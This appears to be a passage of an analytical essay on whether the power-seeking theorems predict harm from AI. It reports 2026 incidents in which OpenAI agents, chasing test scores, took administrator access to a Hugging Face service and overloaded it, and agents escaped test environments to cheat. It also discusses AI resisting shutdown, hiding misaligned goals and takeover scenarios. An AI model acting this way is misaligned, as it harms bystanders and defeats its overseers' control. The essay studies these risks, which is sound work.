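The case in the first row is the closest of these to the economists' problem of a shared resource. The agents had administrator access for eight days before the service failed, and OpenAI attributes the failure to the volume of their activity. Other users could still use the service until the agents used too much of it, much as B could share the water with A until A's holding passed a threshold.

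OpenAI's later losses came directly from its own decisions to contain the agents. It shut down the family of research models by 23 July, except for one version that it found and stopped six days later, and on 25 July it ended all training of the model at the centre of the attack. The last row of the table shows that unauthorised access need not cause much further loss, at least when the agents use an account only to store files.

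Hugging Face's loss followed from the agents' gain in access, because without that access there would have been nothing to clean up. But the agents gained it while pursuing a test score, and OpenAI had chances to stop them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to unusual activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test, and the response team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company failed to act on. Under closer supervision, the same models might not have harmed Hugging Face.

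### Unnoticed cases and access that did not last

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

We cannot use such incident reports to estimate how often an agent's gain in access harms someone. People investigate when an alarm goes off or something breaks, so the record omits agents that gained access without leaving a trace. It also omits agents whose wider access helped everyone, because nobody files an incident report about them. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which the company detected and disclosed on 16 July, went unexplained until OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) makes the related point that measuring failures like this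 one does not yield a rate of risk for a future catastrophe.

Agents also gained little lasting power in the bargaining experiments and the incidents. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, every negotiation started from scratch, so a seller that made a large profit could not use it to get a better agent or a stronger position in the next deal. Anthropic's market lasted a week. At Hugging Face, many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the company cut off the rest the next day.

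One event at OpenAI came closer to accumulation, because one group of agents benefited from what another group had gained several days earlier. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same software service. OpenAI's staff began removing the agents' accounts early on 20 July.

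## Whether the proofs are enough to predict harm

The agents in the 2026 incidents soon lost the access they had gained. No AI system has yet taken lasting control of resources that people in general depend on, so predictions that one will, and that people will lose as a result, have to rest on argument. The most exact part of that argument is the theorems about single agents, which show that having more options is useful for most goals. The conclusion that others will lose requires at least six further premises.

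| Premise | What the theorems contribute |
|---|---|
| The system pursues goals | They assume this |
| Its goals resemble the assumed distribution | They assume this too, usually by counting every reassignment of rewards equally |
| It seeks power to a large degree | Partial support. They show which of two choices most goals favour, but rarely how much an agent would sacrifice for power |
| The power is rivalrous | Support in special cases, such as constant-sum games between competent players |
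| Others cannot resist or bargain | No support, since most of the theorems have only one agent |
| The loss is large | No support outside toy worlds whose rules already imply it |

A long chain of premises can make harm seem more or less likely than it is. If each of the six premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 per cent. But a low probability for the chain doesn't mean a low probability of harm, because the chain describes just one way harm could happen. A system could also harm people without seeking much power, as OpenAI's agents did when they overloaded a shared service.

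### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

Thorstad concentrates on the third premise. He begins with Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence, which moves from the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad treats these as separate claims and adds a stronger one. Applied to power, they are:

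1. Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The third doesn't follow from the second either. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they would expect to fail.

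Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies to this kind of comparison in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that nobody has ever credibly offered an unambitious person control of the world, so we cannot infer much from the fact that such people haven't sought it. This weakens the evidence from human modesty, but it isn't evidence that AI systems would be immodest.

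Tarsney supports the third claim more directly by arguing that near-absolute power is less appealing if seeking it has serious downsides for the agent or the agent can already expect to do well without it. Suppose an AI system's best possible outcome is worth 1 to it, and an attempted takeover would yield 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the system can expect 0.9 by cooperating with people, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If cooperation is worth only 0.1, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. How far an agent goes in seeking power therefore depends on its strength and what others offer it, as well as its goals.

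Thorstad is right to separate the three claims, and the theorems do not establish the third. But he is arguing against the prediction of an existential catastrophe, and an agent can harm others with much less power than a catastrophe would require, as the assistant did when it shut the bystander in a hallway while only trying to help its user.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to supply the missing steps in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). As Thorstad presents the argument, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

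1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
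6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

This argument includes facts about developers and markets that the theorems leave out. Its fourth premise also concerns power over humans, which POWER doesn't measure. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith argues that power helps with objectives "almost by definition", so an agent acting on problematic objectives will generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep it. Other things are not equal in Thorstad's bank robbery case.

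Whether the proofs predict harm therefore depends largely on how badly misaligned the systems are. By the usual definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly be a threat. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system assigns far too little disvalue to disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the system's other goals can become valuable enough to outweigh that disvalue.

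Suppose a well-designed system would value the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000,000. A system that underweights it, at only −1,000, would accept it for a gain of 2,000. Another system might use the right figure of −1,000,000 but gain 1 from every factory it builds. If it could build ten million factories by taking over, the gain would far exceed the loss.

Training can produce the wrong goals in two familiar ways. Designers may reward a poor substitute for what they want. One agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

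Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that none of the known cases comes close to the misalignment the argument needs. Language models understand instructions and morality much better. He tried GPT-4o on Stuart Russell's example of a goal that a machine might take too literally. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

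The test shows that GPT-4o could state those reasons, but not that a system would act on them when it could gain by ignoring them. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it as unethical. That case is far from the disempowerment of humanity, but it shows that moral understanding is not enough to prevent harmful conduct.

Thorstad (2024) gave an earlier version of his argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. There he distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation, and held that anyone who expects a superintelligent system to lack moral motivation has to argue for that claim. The incident provides some evidence that this motivation is weak in current systems, but no evidence about how common such weakness would be in much more capable ones.

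Thorstad also reports an argument by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, because AI systems are difficult to interpret and a system with such goals may have a reason to hide them. We would expect a reassuring answer to the cancer question both from a system with good motives and from one concealing bad ones. The answer is therefore weak evidence of safety, but this doesn't make concealed goals likely.

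### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad's June 2026 paper makes three objections to inferring catastrophe from Turner and colleagues' theorems. He calls one of them "premise shifting". The theorems support the claim that agents will tend to resist being shut down. This would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system would try in the first place. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just as useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales.

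The best reply, in the spirit of Carlsmith's argument, is that an agent could disempower people as a means to some other goal. An agent that wants to finish a project, and expects people to switch it off first, has a reason to stop them. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw fully disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown. Whether they would depends on their other options, which might include hiding, copying themselves to other computers, or persuading people to leave them running.

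Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives a reason to expect a superintelligent system to kill people. Those who built it might build a rival, and killing them would probably be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter replied that a superintelligent system would have the resources to assign several AI guards to every human being. If so, people would lose the ability to build a rival but could keep much else. The theorems about shutdown do not establish which method an agent would choose.

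Thorstad also objects that the threat may be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Since Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world in the model, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Developers could then avoid the danger by telling agents about Dreamland.

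An obvious response is that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this response but thinks it undermines the original result. Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle in any of 97 states in Dreamland or 3 states outside it. If all 100 rewards are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1 as before, the agent enters Dreamland for 97 per cent of goals. If all the Dreamland states share one random reward, the figure falls to 25 per cent.

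Defenders of the theorems can reply that real goals usually concern the outside world. An agent that wants to cure cancer has no use for Dreamland or for being switched off, but it may care a great deal which of the outside states it reaches. Dreamland would also be a poor commercial solution. Yudkowsky points out that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. These replies show that Dreamland is no real remedy, but they rely on added facts about goals and developers, because the number of states alone is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

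Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose it values shutdown at 3, two states in a left-hand room at 2 each, and two states in a right-hand room at 1 each. It will shut itself down. If shutdown and one of the right-hand states swapped values, it would enter the right-hand room, but we learn little from this unless the agent could easily have had the swapped values.

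Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with the two values swapped would rob her. He doubts that he could easily have become such a person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If we add the options of blackmail and murder, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but adding these options does not make him more dangerous.

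Ngo and Bales would answer that training can leave important parts of a system's goals undetermined. For example, the agent with the keys came to value something its designers had wanted only as a means. It would therefore be wrong to assume either that training rules out all the bad alternatives or that they are all equally likely. The risk of harm depends on which goals are compatible with a system's training and how likely training is to produce each of them.

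### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorems concern optimal policies, whereas training produces a system through many small adjustments that make rewarded behaviour more likely. The resulting system may not aim at the reward, and it may not find the best way to pursue whatever it does aim at. Thorstad distinguishes external optimisation (what training rewards) from internal optimisation (what the system learns to pursue, if anything).

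Turner has similar reservations about how people use his results. The original paper warns that learned policies are rarely optimal, and the later note on his website about reward and goals raises a more basic problem. If reward functions do not specify goals, a proof about most reward functions does not prove the same about most of the goals that systems will learn. In the example where 2/3 of reward functions favour the path with more options, it does not follow that 2/3 of trained systems would take it.

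Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bridge this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that a trained agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either accept or avoid it. The proof excludes goals that conflict with the training rewards, which partly answers Thorstad's objection about rearranged values.

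For example, suppose training has fixed the value that a far-sighted agent places on shutdown at s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then encounters n new situations where it could stay permanently, whose rewards are still independent random numbers. It accepts shutdown only if all of them are worth less than s, which has a probability of sⁿ.

| Value of shutdown (s) | Chance of avoiding shutdown with 2 new situations | With 20 new situations |
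|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 88% |

Training makes a large difference when there are few new situations, but much less when there are many. This supports Krakovna and Kramár's concern that good behaviour in training may not last. But the calculation assumes that the values of new situations are random and unrelated to what the agent has learned. An agent that had learned to value open chests would judge a new room by its chests, and one that had learned to defer to its operators might accept shutdown no matter how many new rooms there were.

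Thorstad includes Krakovna and Kramár's result among those that concern shutdown and keeping options open but do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. That is fair, but Krakovna and Kramár ask a more useful question than how many of all possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. To answer it for real systems, researchers would need experiments that measure how learned goals extend to new situations.

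### Whether AI takeover means human disempowerment

An AI system might gain great power without people being disempowered. Bales separates the two in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asking what each would consist of and what else has to be true for one to lead to the other. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of the outcomes they cover could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues' POWER matches none of the three.

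Suppose an AI system takes over every government and power station and then gives people whatever they ask for. People have been disempowered in the sense that they have lost political control and can no longer overrule the system. Their worst case is also much worse, because the system could cut off their supplies at any time. But given what the system actually does, most people may be able to achieve more than before, and in that sense they would not be disempowered.

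Bales's question therefore shows a weakness in Carlsmith's fifth and sixth premises. The fifth is easier to establish if "disempowerment" means only that people lose control, but the sixth then needs a further argument that losing control would be a catastrophe. If the word means that people can attain very little, the sixth is much more plausible, but the fifth is harder to establish. Using the word in different senses in the two premises would make the argument look stronger than it is.

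Tarsney lists three reasons why an AI system's gain in power might be catastrophic for people. Losing control might be catastrophic in itself. The system might use its power for a final goal that is catastrophic for people, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or the best way for it to gain power might involve killing or enslaving people so that they could never threaten it. In the last two cases, people would certainly be able to attain much less. The first case depends on how much people value governing themselves, and someone can reasonably regard losing control as a great loss even if all their other wishes come true.

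### Whether a dominant AI would leave people a small share

Suppose that an AI system can take everything and people can no longer resist. In the economic models, a stronger agent left others something if it eventually had enough. A system with unlimited wants would never have enough, but it might still spare people if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligent system would not spare us merely because doing so would take few of its resources. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap to keep the Earth lit, giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't send you the money just because he can afford to.

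In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two also note that a person needs about 100 watts to live, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is only about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. They reply that the system would still use this energy for something else unless it cared more about keeping people alive, just as most people don't feed the nearest anthill even though they could easily afford the sugar.

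Trade may not help if people have little to offer. Yudkowsky accepts that trade can benefit even a side that is worse at producing everything, but that argument assumes both sides will continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, a horse's work was not always worth the hay it needed to live. Likewise, a superintelligent system might produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in return for it.

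In a comment on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a system would give up very few resources by sparing people, but he drew a different conclusion. If killing people would increase the system's resources by only one part in a billion or a trillion, even a very weak preference about what happens to them would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend much more than that to protect the environment, or even to treat fictional characters well.

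Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the largest drawback of keeping people alive would be a delay in the system's industrial expansion, probably of less than a month.

| What the system would preserve | Estimated cost | Who gives the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output | Soares and Yudkowsky |
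| People it could gain resources by killing | 1 part in a billion to 1 in a trillion of its resources | Christiano |
| The Earth without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably less than 1 part in a billion of its long-run resources | Greenblatt |
| People only as digital copies of their minds | Around 1 part in a trillion, or less | Greenblatt |

The two sides also agree about a system that has no reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt expects that everyone would die if such a system held all the power, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Yudkowsky says that his comparison with Arnault refutes only the argument that the size of the solar system would protect us, and was never meant to show that the system would be indifferent.

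They differ mainly over how likely a powerful AI system is to care at least a little about people, in a way that would lead it to spare them. Soares thinks making a system care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks a system's preferences will probably be messy, and that there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Greenblatt puts the chance that a system would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. One reader of his notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

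Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem compares what an agent gains from a region's resources with what it could lose by spoiling the region. If the Earth adds only a billionth to what the agent can achieve, the theorem stops applying once the agent's concern for the state of the Earth exceeds that billionth. Abundant resources elsewhere therefore greatly reduce how much concern would be enough to protect people, although they don't protect people from an indifferent agent. In the grid world with the shared key, the corresponding threshold was 1/90.

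A little concern may still not help if it is the wrong kind. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky describe several ways this could happen. A system might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or alter them to suit its other preferences. It might treat all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

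This is a good argument against expecting a wonderful future from a system that cares slightly about people, but a weaker one for extinction, because people would survive in some of these examples. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he wouldn't call it survival if the system replaced people with an improved imitation, so part of the apparent disagreement is about what counts as killing us.

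Christiano's comparison with human spending shows only that one kind of intelligent being spends small amounts on many things besides its own interests. AI systems learn from human writing, so they may pick up some of the same concerns, but they develop very differently from people. Even among humans, a willingness to pay for many small causes doesn't ensure that anyone pays for a particular one. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 purchases, he would run out of money after fewer than three billion of them, with most possible purchases still unmade.

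Greenblatt allows that a small motivation to spare people may not be enough. A system might be unwilling to accept even a short delay, or might never act on such a minor aim. Several systems might also be racing one another and unable to agree to spare people. He puts the combined probability of these problems at about 20 per cent and the probability that the motivation exists at 85 per cent. This leaves a chance of about 70 per cent that the motivation exists and is enough to keep industrial expansion from killing most people.

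People could also die during the takeover itself. Christiano thinks a weak AI system might kill many people to win, and that systems fighting one another might seize resources that people need. Soares expects less of this because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Taking these dangers into account, Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die in a takeover by misaligned AI, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

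These probabilities are personal judgements about systems that do not yet exist. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The estimates help show where the disagreement lies, but no theorem or experiment supports 85 per cent over 10 per cent. Soares and Yudkowsky have shown that an AI's wealth would not make it generous, and Christiano and Greenblatt have shown that it might not need to be very generous. The case for confidence in either outcome is much weaker than the case for these two points.

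People who survived could still lose almost everything they might have had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a future, in which people live well on relatively few resources but never regain control. The reader who gave the low estimate offered an example. Suppose an AI system values each human death at −1, each star it uses for its own purposes at +1,000, and each star it gives to people at +10. It would give up millions of stars to avoid killing eight billion people, and keep the rest.

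How much people would lose in that future depends on their goals and on the baseline. Someone who wants only a long and comfortable life might be able to attain more than they can today, but someone who hopes that humanity will settle other stars would lose nearly all of what they could have attained without the takeover.
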